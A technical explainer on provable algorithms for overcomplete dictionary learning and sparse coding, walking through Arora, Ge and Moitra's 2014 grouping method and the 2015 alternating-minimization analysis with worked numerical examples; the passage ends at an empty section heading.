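# Provable algorithms for dictionary learning and sparse coding by Sanjeev Arora and co-authors

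## What is dictionary learning, and why was it hard to prove that it works?

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of unknown directions from data in which every vector is a sum of a few of them. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave an efficient algorithm that provably does this when there are more directions than dimensions. Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that a much simpler method also works if it starts close enough to the answer, and showed how to find such a start. People who interpret neural networks cite this work because they have the same problem. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used dictionary learning to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with no list of the true features to check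 against. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, complain that such studies often lack rigorous guarantees, and build their own theory partly on the 2014 paper.

### The problem

Write one data vector, or sample, as y, a column of n numbers. The model is

y = Ax.

Here A is the dictionary, a matrix with n rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a vector of length one. The code x is a vector of m coefficients, one for each atom, that give the amount of each atom in y. Most of them are zero. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form the sample's support, and the sparsity k is the largest number of atoms that any sample uses. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m greater than n) is overcomplete. The learner gets many samples y and has to find A without seeing their codes.

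In a simple two-dimensional example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each sample uses only one of them, so k = 1. The sample (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third atom, so its code is (0, 0, 2). But it is also 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second, which gives the code (1.2, 1.6, 0). Every point in the plane has infinitely many codes, and only the sparsity requirement singles out (0, 0, 2) for this sample. A plot of a few hundred samples would show three lines through the origin, one along each atom. If samples could mix two atoms in any proportion, the lines would disappear, because combinations of any two of these atoms cover the whole plane.

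Even when the lines are visible, the data don't determine the order of the atoms or their signs. Any line could be the first column of A, and an atom could point either way along its line, since 2 times (0.6, 0.8) is the same vector as −2 times (−0.6, −0.8). Three atoms can go in 6 orders with 8 choices of sign, so 48 different dictionaries fit the same samples equally well. To "recover" a dictionary therefore means to recover it up to order and sign. The usual measure of success is the column-wise error, which is the largest distance between a learned atom and the true atom it is matched to, after flipping signs where needed.

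A problem of realistic size might have n = 50,000 dimensions, m = 100,000 atoms, k = 10 active atoms per sample, and nonzero coefficients of 1 or −1. These numbers only illustrate scale. The theorems don't specify their constants, so we can't confirm from such numbers that a theorem applies.

### When the dictionary is already known

Suppose A is known and we only need to find the code of a given y. This problem is called sparse recovery, and it is not obviously easy. The equation y = Ax has 50,000 constraints and 100,000 unknowns, and trying every possible support of 10 atoms would take about 3 × 10⁴³ attempts. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review the result that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm handles every dictionary unless P = NP.

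The problem is hard for dictionaries in which atoms nearly coincide or different small groups of atoms can combine to give nearly the same vector. Incoherence is a condition that excludes such dictionaries. A dictionary is μ-incoherent if any two of its atoms have an inner product of at most μ/√n in absolute value. For atoms of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so a small value means they are nearly perpendicular. They cannot all be exactly perpendicular when the number of atoms, m, exceeds the dimension, n.

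A standard example combines n "spike" atoms (vectors with a single nonzero entry) with n sine-wave atoms. Moitra, in *Algorithms for Dictionary Learning*, gives μ = 1 for this dictionary. Using the same value in the large example limits the overlap between any two atoms to 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. Arora and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen dictionary is incoherent with high probability even when m is as large as n¹⁰⁰, provided μ may grow like log n.

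Small overlaps let a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit find the right atoms. It picks the atom whose inner product with y is largest in absolute value, subtracts the best fit using the atoms picked so far, and repeats on what is left. In the large example, an atom in the sample contributes 1 to its own inner product, and the nine other active atoms can reduce that by at most 0.0045 each, so the total is at least about 0.96. An atom outside the support has at most ten small overlaps, which add up to at most 0.045. The first pick is therefore always an atom in the sample, and Bruckstein and colleagues show that the same kind of comparison works at every later step.

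Now raise k. At k = 111 the two bounds are 0.51 and 0.50, and just beyond that they cross.

The same limit on k also guarantees that the code is unique. If y had two different codes with k atoms each, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k atoms that cancels exactly. Each of the other atoms can offset at most a fraction μ/√n of the one with the largest coefficient, so cancelling it takes at least √n/μ others. In the example, the cancellation needs at least 225 atoms, but two codes of 111 atoms each contain at most 222.

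So for an incoherent dictionary, sparse recovery is easy whenever

k ≤ √n/(2μ),

which is about 111 here. Arora, Ge and Moitra credit this form of the limit to David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo, who proved it for a different method, basis pursuit. Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those that reproduce y, and a standard linear program can do that.

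The limit is cautious because it assumes that all the small overlaps add up in the worst possible way. Some dictionaries have a property called restricted isometry, meaning that every small group of atoms is close to perpendicular, and for these basis pursuit works for far larger k. But the two papers assume incoherence, and for incoherent dictionaries √n/(2μ) is the natural limit to compare against. Learning a dictionary is presumably at least as hard as using a known one, so if an algorithm can learn A at sparsities close to this limit, not knowing A at the start reduces the range of sparsities it can handle very little.

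### Codes need the dictionary, and the dictionary needs codes

A learner could compute the codes by sparse recovery given the dictionary A, or compute A by routine least squares given the codes, but it starts with neither. Arora, Ge and Moitra call this a cyclic dependence, and their paper is mainly about breaking it.

The same difficulty appears in the geometry of the problem. Suppose the learner searches for the A and the codes that minimize the reconstruction error, the total squared distance between each y and Ax. The true dictionary and codes give zero error, and they still do if the sign of every atom and every coefficient is flipped. But the midpoint between these two solutions is a dictionary of zeros, which reconstructs nothing. A convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, cannot rise between two minima, so the reconstruction error is not convex. The usual theory of optimization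 therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will find the true dictionary.

People searched for dictionaries anyway, with good results. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. In their 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and minimized the reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that spread their activity over many coefficients. For each patch they held the atoms fixed and adjusted the code, and after every 100 patches they changed the atoms slightly to reduce the same objective. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 atoms, which had started as random noise, had become localized, oriented patterns at various scales, much like the receptive fields of real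 cells. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find directions in data, does not produce such patterns.

A less famous experiment in the paper is more relevant to recovery. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from components they had chosen, and their method found those components from random starting points. The dictionary for natural images had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so by that count it was not overcomplete. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) addressed the overcomplete case.

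Engineers then sped up both halves of the loop. The method of optimal directions (MOD), by Kjersti Engan and colleagues, finds codes with a fast pursuit algorithm and then computes the best dictionary for those codes in one step. If the columns of Y are the samples and the columns of X are their codes, that dictionary is YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, with its columns rescaled to length one.

*K-SVD*, by Aharon, Elad and colleagues, instead updates one atom at a time. It takes only the samples that currently use the atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best explains the remainder. This direction replaces the atom, and the same step updates the atom's coefficients. All these methods are forms of alternating minimization, which repeatedly estimates the codes from the current dictionary and then the dictionary from the codes.

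The inventors of these methods could prove rather little about them. Aharon and colleagues show that if the coding step always succeeds, the error never rises and K-SVD settles in a local minimum. But a local minimum need not be the true dictionary, and they acknowledge that the method can get trapped. They offer practical remedies, such as replacing atoms that few samples use and removing one of any two atoms that have grown too similar.

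Their own test went beyond what the theory could guarantee. They generated 1,500 samples from a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, using three atoms per sample, and counted how many of the true atoms each method found. With three atoms per sample, the incoherence guarantee requires every pair of atoms to overlap by less than 0.2. Two random directions in 20 dimensions typically overlap by about that much, and 50 atoms form 1,225 pairs, so the guarantee did not cover even the coding step, where the true dictionary is already known.

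A proof for alternating minimization has to deal with the early rounds, when the guess at A may be far from the truth. Arora, Ge and Moitra observe that basis pursuit can then behave erratically. Bad codes produce a bad dictionary, which may become coherent, and sparse recovery with a coherent dictionary has no guarantee either. In practice, alternating minimization often avoids these problems. Arora and colleagues, who set out to explain this success in a 2015 paper, wrote that practitioners regarded sparse coding as a solved problem, and that the heuristics were faster than the newer algorithms with proofs, needed fewer samples and gave better answers.

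### The one earlier guarantee

Before 2013, one efficient algorithm had been proved to work, and it avoided the loop. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) presented it in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* for the case where A is square (m = n) and invertible and the data contain no noise.

Spielman and colleagues look at rows instead of columns. The samples are the columns of a matrix Y and their codes are the columns of a matrix X, so Y = AX. Each row of X lists the coefficients of one atom across all the samples, and it is mostly zeros. Because A is invertible, the rows of Y and the rows of X span the same space, which the learner can compute from Y. A combination of two or more rows of X tends to have fewer zeros than a single row, so the sparsest vectors in the space are the rows of X. They find these rows with a series of linear programs and then solve for A. They prove that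 this works for k up to about √n, given somewhat more than n² samples, and that methods of this style fail once k passes roughly √(n log n).

This method does not work for overcomplete dictionaries. In the example of three atoms in the plane, extracting the third row of X from Y requires a vector perpendicular to the first two atoms but not to the third. The first two atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is zero. In general, Y has n rows and X has m, so when m exceeds n, the rows of X cannot all lie in the span of the rows of Y. Arora, Ge and Moitra add that the algorithm does not tolerate noise. Most applications call for overcomplete dictionaries, for which there was no guarantee.

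### Why the samples have to be random

A theorem about learning a dictionary needs assumptions about both the dictionary and the samples. No method can find an atom that never occurs in the samples, or separate two atoms that always occur together in the same proportion, because the data then contain only their sum. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the same point about language models, where nothing could disentangle two features that always coincide.

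Older results show that the dictionary is determined if the learner has k + 1 samples, in general position, for every possible support. In the large example, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ samples. A random model avoids the need for so many. If the supports and coefficients are drawn from a reasonably spread-out distribution, a moderate number of samples is very likely to contain enough variety. Just to see every atom at least once takes on the order of (m/k) log m samples, or a little over 100,000 in the same example.

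The two papers make broadly the same assumptions about that distribution. Each sample uses at most k atoms, and all atoms are about equally common. Each is active in a fraction of samples within a constant factor of k/m, which is one in 10,000 in the example. Both papers also limit how often atoms occur together. The 2015 paper assumes that any given pair occurs together about as often as it would if atoms occurred independently, on the order of k²/m², or once in 100 million samples. The main theorem of the 2014 paper requires only an upper bound on how often atoms occur together, but for groups of three or more.

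The remaining conditions concern the coefficients. The coefficients average to zero, so the contributions of other atoms cancel over many samples. Each nonzero coefficient has an absolute value above some fixed constant, because an atom with a very small coefficient would be indistinguishable from the overlaps of the others. Given the support, the coefficients are independent, though the 2015 paper instead assumes that they are pairwise independent and have thin tails. Both papers also allow Gaussian noise added to Ax.

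These restrictions are significant, but much weaker than full independence. If the entries of the code were independent and not Gaussian, an older technique called independent component analysis could recover the dictionary, and later versions of it handle the overcomplete case. According to Arora, Ge and Moitra, those later versions require any four atoms to appear independently of one another. Their own algorithm still works when groups of atoms occur together several times more often than they would by chance, as long as that factor is bounded.

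## How does the 2014 algorithm find a dictionary without a first guess?

Because the codes and the dictionary are each hard to find without the other, Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm first finds which samples contain the same atom, without knowing what the atom is or how much of it each sample contains. Once all the samples with a given atom are grouped together, the atom is fairly easy to estimate. Moitra, in *New Algorithms for Dictionary Learning*, describes this approach as learning the supports of the codes first.

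### Joining samples that share an atom

The algorithm starts by comparing samples in pairs. Take y = Ax and y′ = Ax′, and write Aᵢ for atom number i. The inner product of the two samples is

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xᵢ x′ⱼ ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over every atom i in y and every atom j in y′. If the samples have no atom in common, incoherence keeps every term small. If they share exactly one atom, that atom's inner product with itself is 1, so with coefficients of ±1 one term is 1 or −1 and the rest are still small. Arora and colleagues therefore draw an edge between two samples whenever their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. They call the result the connection graph.

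In the large example, with ten atoms per sample and overlaps of at most 0.0045, two samples with no common atom produce 100 small terms. If all the terms had the maximum size and the same sign, they would sum to 0.447, just under the threshold. At k = 11, the sum could reach 0.54, making a false edge possible. This worst-case argument works only if k²μ/√n is below 1/2, which limits k to roughly n^(1/4).

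The coefficients have random signs, though, so the terms mostly cancel. A sum of k² terms with random signs is typically about k times as large as a single term. The sum's typical size is then at most kμ/√n, or about 0.045 in the example, and it stays below 1/2 until k is near √n.

Knowing the sum's typical size isn't enough, because the algorithm compares every pair of samples, and even a one-in-a-million chance of error per pair would produce many false edges. Arora and colleagues use the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds how often a sum of this kind strays far from its average. They show that the whole graph very likely has no false edges if k ≤ c√n/(μ log n) for some small constant c. Leaving out the c, that limit is about 21 in the example.

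Random signs also cause the test to miss some pairs. Two samples that share two atoms can get +1 from one atom and −1 from the other, and then no edge appears. This hardly matters in the example, because about one pair of samples in 1,000 shares an atom and only about one in two million shares two or more.

### Working out which atom they share

An edge means that two samples share an atom, but it doesn't identify which one. If a sample has edges to two others, it may share one atom with one neighbour and a different atom with the other. The groups also overlap, since each sample belongs to k of them. In *Detecting overlapping communities, and theoretical frameworks for learning deep nets and dictionaries*, Arora and Simchowitz (2015) compare the groups to communities in a social network. On this problem, the running time of earlier algorithms for finding overlapping communities would grow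 faster than any polynomial in k. Arora and colleagues devised a simpler method that counts the common neighbours of three samples.

Suppose the three samples all contain the same atom. A random fourth sample contains that atom with probability about k/m. If it does, it is unlikely to contain any of the other atoms in the three supports, and when it contains none of them, it has an edge to all three samples. So the fourth sample is a common neighbour with probability at least k/(2m).

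Now suppose no atom is in all three samples. The fourth sample can still have an edge to each of them if it contains three different atoms, one from each support. The chance that it contains any atom from a given support is at most k²/m, so the chance that it does this three times over is at most k⁶/m³. It could also contain one atom that two of the supports share, plus another atom from the remaining support. If the first two supports have a atoms in common, this has probability at most (ka/m)(k²/m) = k³a/m². With b and c for the overlaps of the other two pairs, Arora and colleagues bound the total by

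k⁶/m³ + 3k³(a + b + c)/m²,

where the factor of 3 leaves some slack.

With the example's 10⁸ samples, three samples that share an atom have at least 5,000 common neighbours on average. Three samples in which each pair shares a different atom (a = b = c = 1) have at most about 90. The algorithm sets the cutoff at pk/(10m), which is 1,000 here, where p is the number of samples. Even the largest possible overlaps (a + b + c = 15) would raise the upper bound from 90 to only 450, which is still below the cutoff.

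The gap narrows as k grows. The test works only if k/m is much larger than k⁶/m³, so k has to stay below about m^(2/5), or 100 in the example. Arora and Simchowitz describe a version that counts the common neighbours of only two samples. The same kind of calculation shows that k then has to stay below about m^(1/3), or 46.

To build the groups, the algorithm picks a random edge and collects every sample that passes the triple test with the edge's two endpoints. If the endpoints share exactly one atom, the collection is all the samples with that atom. If they share two atoms, the collection contains both atoms' groups, so it is strictly larger than either group. The algorithm deletes a collection when a strictly smaller one also contains both endpoints. About m log² m random edges, or 13 million in the example, are enough to find every atom's group. Each group has about 10,000 samples.

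### From groups to atoms

The algorithm splits each group by the sign of the shared atom before averaging, because the atom appears with a positive sign about as often as with a negative one and would cancel out in a plain average. If two samples share only this atom, their inner product is positive when the atom has the same sign in both and negative otherwise. Such pairs are easy to recognise because they appear together in no other group. If two samples also share other atoms, the algorithm compares both with a third sample that shares only this atom with either one. It then averages the samples in the larger subset.

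In the example, each half has about 5,000 samples, and each sample is the atom plus nine other atoms with random signs. Those nine add up to a vector of length about 3. Averaging over 5,000 samples shrinks that length to 3/√5,000, so the estimate is about 0.04 away from the true atom. Four times as many samples would halve the error.

Arora and colleagues also analyse estimating the atom with the group's top singular vector, the direction in which its samples vary most. This direction is close to the shared atom because every sample in the group contains that atom, while any other atom is in only about one in 10,000 of them. K-SVD updates its atoms in much the same way, but it chooses the samples using its current guess at the dictionary.

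The singular vector works even if the coefficients don't average to zero, but its error doesn't vanish with more samples. Arora and colleagues bound the error by a constant times the larger of kμ/√n and √(k/m), which is 0.045 in the example. Arora and Simchowitz get a much smaller bound, on the order of k/n (0.0002 in the example), by also assuming that the dictionary matrix cannot stretch any vector by much more than a factor of √(m/n).

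### Refining the estimate

The last stage is a form of alternating minimization called IterativeAverage. It takes a fresh batch of samples and a dictionary that is already close to the true one. For each sample, it keeps the atoms whose inner product with the sample exceeds 1/2 in absolute value and finds their coefficients by least squares. To update an atom, it takes the samples where that atom's inner product is above +1/2, subtracts the estimated contributions of the other atoms, averages what is left and rescales the result to length one.

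The other atoms are slightly wrong, so the subtraction leaves a residue, but the residue has random signs and averages out. The error in the atom being updated is harder to remove. The least-squares fit attributes part of the needed correction to the other atoms in the sample, and the subtraction discards that part. But two samples with this atom usually have no other atom in common, and the same correction cannot lie entirely along two unrelated sets of atoms, so the subtraction cannot discard all of it from both samples. By the estimate in the proof, only about 80% of the error remains after each round, apart from small terms. At that rate, just over 30 rounds reduce an error of 0.001 to one in a million.

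The proof requires a starting error below 1/(100k), which is 0.001 in the example. The average over 5,000 samples was off by 0.04, and meeting the requirement by averaging alone would take about 1,800 times as many samples. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main result, Theorem 1.4, combines these stages. For data without noise, the algorithm returns a dictionary with column-wise error at most ε, with high probability, provided that

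k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n)).

The number of samples, p, has to be on the order of

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/ε),

and the running time is about p²n, up to logarithmic factors. Roughly speaking, the terms pay for the grouping, for a good enough start and for the refinement. Only the refinement term depends on ε, and only through its logarithm, so extra accuracy is cheap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the required number of samples grows by a factor of σ²/ε². Arora and colleagues note that a dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable with noise, even for a dictionary with one atom.

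When m is not much larger than n and both are very large, m^(2/5) is the stricter of the two limits on k. Arora and colleagues relax it by testing groups of ℓ samples instead of three. The probability that a random sample contains a different atom from each of the ℓ supports is at most about (k²/m)^ℓ. For this to be well below k/m, k has to be below about m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)). The exponent is 2/5 for ℓ = 3 and 3/7 for ℓ = 4, and it approaches 1/2 as ℓ grows. A random sample could also share atoms with all ℓ supports while containing fewer than ℓ of their atoms, if some of those atoms are in several supports. Most of the extra work in the proof is to show that there are few ways for this to happen when no two supports overlap much.

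The method cannot handle k beyond √m, because at that point two random samples share about one atom on average and an edge gives little information. The running time also rises steeply as k approaches this limit. In their 2015 paper, Arora and colleagues give the running time for k up to n^(1/2−γ)/μ as n raised to a power proportional to 1/γ.

Theorem 1.6 makes weaker assumptions. The coefficients need not average to zero and can depend on one another, and atoms can occur together considerably more often than by chance. Without random signs, only the worst-case edge test is available, so k can be at most about n^(1/4)/√μ or m^(1/4), and slightly less if pairs of atoms are strongly correlated. The algorithm uses singular vectors, and its error stays on the order of k√μ/n^(1/4) however many samples there are. This quantity is 0.67 in the example, while two perpendicular atoms are only 1.41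 apart, so the guarantee is of little use at this scale. Arora and colleagues only sketch the proof and present the theorem as an illustration of what the approach can do.

### A concurrent approach

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) independently had almost the same idea in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. They also connect samples with large inner products, and for each edge they pair the common neighbours of its endpoints at random. If nearly all the pairs are connected, the endpoints share a single atom, and the top singular vector of the neighbours estimates that atom. This takes only about m log m samples, but k can be at most about n^(1/4) and m^(1/4). Agarwal and colleagues need coefficients of ±1 only to recover the dictionary exactly. Their approximate result allows coefficients of different sizes, although Arora and colleagues describe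 the work as limited to ±1.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues then studied the refinement in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013). They alternate between a version of basis pursuit and least squares, and prove that the error at least halves each round if k is below about n^(1/6) and the starting error is below 1/(2592k²). For k = 10, the starting error must be below about 0.000004, which is far stricter than the limit for IterativeAverage.

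Their experiments suggest that such requirements are very conservative. With 100 dimensions, 200 atoms, three atoms per sample and about 8,000 samples, the clustering step gave an error of 0.56, measured as the sine of the angle to the true atom. Alternating minimization reduced the error to 0.000001, even though the starting error was more than 10,000 times larger than the proof allows. The number of samples needed also grew only in proportion to m, while the theorem requires about m².

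*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, by Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), combines the two stages to recover the dictionary to any accuracy from about m² samples. It reuses the same samples in every round, whereas IterativeAverage needs fresh ones. But k must be below about n^(1/9) and m^(1/8). Ignoring constants, that allows about 3 atoms per sample in the example, compared with about 21 for Theorem 1.4. Of these results, only Arora, Ge and Moitra's therefore gets close to the sparse-recovery limit.

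### The cost

Getting that close is expensive. Leaving out logarithms, the grouping needs m²/k² samples, or 10⁸ in the example, and the algorithm compares every pair of them. That is about 5 × 10¹⁵ inner products of vectors with 50,000 entries each, and the resulting graph has about 5 × 10¹² edges. (The 2015 method needs only about mk samples per step, or a million, again leaving out logarithms.)

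Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for large problems, and suggest using the idea without the full procedure. In their experiments, they built the connection graph, found approximate groups with a fast heuristic called the truncated power method, and used those groups to give K-SVD a good starting point. They report that this converged much faster than K-SVD alone and succeeded more often, but they give no figures.

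They also saw K-SVD do worse when the nonzero coefficients did not average to zero. They took this as some evidence that practical methods need the zero average that their best theorem assumes.

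## Why does the simple method of the 2015 paper reach the right dictionary?

The 2014 algorithm came with a proof, but plain alternating minimization worked better in practice. In their 2015 paper, Arora and colleagues compare this to linear programming, where designing a new algorithm with a guarantee (the ellipsoid method) was easier than explaining why the older simplex method works so well.

### Descending a function that the learner can't compute

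The reconstruction error isn't convex when both the dictionary and the codes are unknown, but it would be if the codes were known. Write A for the true dictionary and x for the true code of a sample y, as before, and B for the learner's current guess at A. With the true codes filled in, the reconstruction error

f(B) = Σ ‖y − Bx‖²

is a quadratic function of B. It is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at B = A, and gradient descent would get there from any start.

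The learner can't compute f without the true codes. The paper's central idea is that alternating minimization still moves roughly downhill on f. Its steps use estimated codes, so they differ from the gradient of f, but they only have to be close enough to it.

Definition 5 in the paper makes "close enough" precise. Suppose the algorithm updates an atom Bᵢ by subtracting ηg, where g is a direction and η is the step size. The direction is (α, β, ε)-correlated with the true atom Aᵢ if

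⟨g, Bᵢ − Aᵢ⟩ ≥ α‖Bᵢ − Aᵢ‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

The α term requires g to point substantially from the true atom towards the current one, so that subtracting g moves the current atom towards the true one. The β term rules out long steps that go mostly sideways. The ε term allows a small systematic error, or bias.

Theorem 6 follows from expanding a square. After the step, the squared distance to the true atom is

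‖Bᵢ − Aᵢ‖² − 2η⟨g, Bᵢ − Aᵢ⟩ + η²‖g‖².

If η is at most 2β, the condition makes this at most

(1 − 2αη)‖Bᵢ − Aᵢ‖² + 2ηε.

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the squared error and adds back a small amount. After many steps, the squared error is at most about ε/α. The gradient of a well-behaved convex function meets the condition with ε = 0, but the theorem holds for any direction that meets it, even if it isn't the gradient of any function. This let Arora and colleagues choose an update they could analyse.

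### The algorithm

Their main method, Algorithm 2, repeats two operations, with fresh samples each time:

z = threshold(Bᵀy)

B ← B + η × average of (y − Bz) sgn(z)ᵀ

The first line estimates the code by taking the inner product of the sample with every current atom and setting those below C/2 in absolute value to zero. C is the lower limit on the size of a nonzero coefficient, so the cutoff is 1/2 in the example. The method uses the remaining inner products as the coefficients, without the least-squares fit of the 2014 refinement. Basis pursuit is more common, but its solution has no explicit formula in terms of B, which makes it hard to analyse when B is slightly wrong.

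The second line updates the dictionary. For atom i, it takes the residual y − Bz of every sample whose estimated code includes the atom and flips the residual's sign if the coefficient is negative. It then averages over all samples, counting the others as zero. The step size η is on the order of m/k, or 10,000 in the example, because only one sample in 10,000 contains any given atom.

The paper prints a minus sign in front of this step, but it should be a plus sign. Subtracting the average would move each atom away from the true one, and the paper's Lemma 11 describes the update that results from adding it.

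### Why the signs come out right

The proof first shows that when B is close to A, the estimated code almost always has the right support and the right signs (Lemma 10). The inner product of the sample with a current atom is

⟨Bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨Bᵢ, Aᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σ ⟨Bᵢ, Aⱼ⟩xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other atoms in the sample. Suppose that every atom in B is off by 0.05. Then ⟨Bᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ is about 0.999, so the first term is almost exactly the true coefficient. The danger is interference from the sum.

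Each overlap ⟨Bᵢ, Aⱼ⟩ is at most 0.0045 from incoherence plus whatever the error in Bᵢ contributes. Because the atoms in the sample are nearly perpendicular, the squares of the error vector's inner products with them add up to barely more than 0.05², the square of its length. The error therefore cannot contribute 0.05 to each of ten overlaps, which could add up to 0.5. With random signs, the sum of the overlaps has a typical size of at most 0.065. The chance that any of the 100,000 inner products falls on the wrong side of 1/2 is less than one in ten million per sample.

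The same argument explains why the method can start so far from the true dictionary. The starting error only has to be below a small constant divided by log n, and this limit doesn't shrink as k grows. Leaving out the constant, the limit is about 0.09 in the example, compared with 0.001 for the 2014 refinement.

### Where the average step points

Now suppose all the signs are right. Averaging over many samples removes the contributions of the other atoms' coefficients, because they have random signs. According to Lemma 11, what remains of the step for atom i is proportional to

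Aᵢ − ⟨Bᵢ, Aᵢ⟩Bᵢ − (leakage).

Since ⟨Bᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ is close to 1, the first two terms are nearly Aᵢ − Bᵢ, which points from the current atom Bᵢ to the true atom Aᵢ.

The leakage arises because the other atoms in a sample overlap slightly with Aᵢ, so their estimated coefficients absorb a little of Aᵢ. But any given other atom is in only about k/m of the samples that contain Aᵢ. The leakage totals at most about (k/m)‖B‖², where ‖B‖ is the most the matrix B can stretch a vector. The theorem assumes that ‖A‖ is at most a constant times √(m/n). If ‖B‖ is of the same order, the leakage is on the order of k/n, or 0.0002 in the example.

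Small errors in the individual atoms can add up to a large error in the whole dictionary. If 100,000 atoms were all off by 0.05 in the same direction, the combined error could stretch a vector by a factor of 16, while √(m/n) is only 1.4. The theorem therefore also requires ‖B − A‖ ≤ 2‖A‖ at the start, and Arora and colleagues prove that every step preserves this bound.

### What the theorem guarantees

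Theorem 9 puts these pieces together. Given a good enough start, the expected squared error of each atom after s steps is at most

(1 − τ)ˢ × (starting squared error) + O(k/n),

for some τ between 0 and 1/2. The error shrinks geometrically until it is on the order of √(k/n), which is about 0.014 in the example. Each step takes about mk fresh samples, or a million, up to logarithmic factors. The limit on k is again a small constant times √n/(μ log n), and m can be at most a constant times n.

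Most of the remaining 0.014 is an allowance for sampling noise. With unlimited samples, only the leakage is left, and the error falls to order k/n (Theorem 14).

A variant of the algorithm removes the leakage too. Before it updates atom i, it makes all the other current atoms perpendicular to Bᵢ and uses these adjusted atoms to estimate the codes. The other atoms can then overlap only with the part of Aᵢ perpendicular to Bᵢ, so the leakage shrinks along with the error. Theorem 13 shows that the error eventually falls below 1/n raised to any fixed power. Arora and colleagues prove this for exact averages and say that a polynomial number of samples is enough.

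Arora and co-authors also analyse a version of Olshausen and Field's rule, which multiplies the residual by z instead of by its signs. It reaches a root-mean-square error of about k/n per atom. But the proof needs an extra assumption about how often three atoms occur together. It also needs a computationally demanding projection after each step, though this may not be necessary in practice.

### Finding a start that is close enough

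Algorithm 2 can't start from random directions. In the example, the inner product of a random unit vector with a sample is typically about 0.014, far below the cutoff of 1/2. All the estimated codes would be zero, and so would the update.

Arora and colleagues get a start from pairs of samples. They take two samples u and v and compute the matrix

M = average of ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ

over a separate batch of samples y. This is a covariance matrix in which each sample has a weight. Suppose u and v share exactly one atom. A sample y that contains this atom typically has a large inner product with both u and v. Changing the atom's sign in y flips both inner products, so their product keeps the same sign, and all such samples reinforce one another. Samples that overlap with u and v through different atoms have weights of random sign, and their effect mostly cancels. The top singular vector of M is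 then close to the shared atom.

The algorithm also uses the singular values to check whether u and v share exactly one atom. If they share none, no singular value is large, and if they share several, at least two are large. The algorithm keeps the top singular vector only when exactly one singular value is large, discards duplicates, and continues until it has m atoms. Arora and colleagues note that the procedure can also be used when m is unknown.

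A random pair of samples shares a given atom with probability about one in 10⁸, so the algorithm has to try about 10⁸ pairs. But it can form them from roughly m samples and reuse one batch of about mk samples for all the matrices, so it needs only about a million samples, compared with 10⁸ for the 2014 grouping. It is not obviously faster, though. The stated running time, mn²p for p samples, comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations in the example, roughly the same as comparing all pairs of samples in the 2014 method. One step of Algorithm 2 takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations.

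The procedure also needs a stricter incoherence condition. Theorem 19 requires k to be below a small constant times √n/(μ log³ n), whereas the limit that the paper's introduction gives for the whole method has log n in place of log³ n. The difference matters at realistic sizes. In the example, √n/log³ n is about 0.18, so unless the hidden constant is large enough, the theorem does not cover even one active atom per sample. n would have to be around 20 billion for this formula to allow k = 10.

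### More active atoms, at a price

*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) had already handled far more than √n active atoms. Its method looks for directions u in which a high power of ⟨y, u⟩ has a large average. When u is an atom, ⟨y, u⟩ is usually small but occasionally large, and a high power magnifies the large values. The method finds these directions with the sum-of-squares hierarchy, which approximates a hard problem about polynomials by a series of increasingly large convex programs.

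The method of Barak and colleagues runs in polynomial time for k up to n^(1−γ), for any fixed γ > 0. With n = 50,000 and γ = 0.1, that allows about 17,000 active atoms. The method can also handle k equal to a small constant fraction of m, in time n^(O(log n)), and it doesn't require the dictionary to be incoherent.

But the running time limits the accuracy. According to Arora and colleagues, the running time for a column-wise error of ε is n raised to a power that grows polynomially in 1/ε. They say that most applications need ε of about 1/k, which makes the running time exponential. Barak and colleagues describe their algorithm as efficient only in the theoretical sense, and suggest using its output as a starting point for local search.

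### In what sense is it "neural"?

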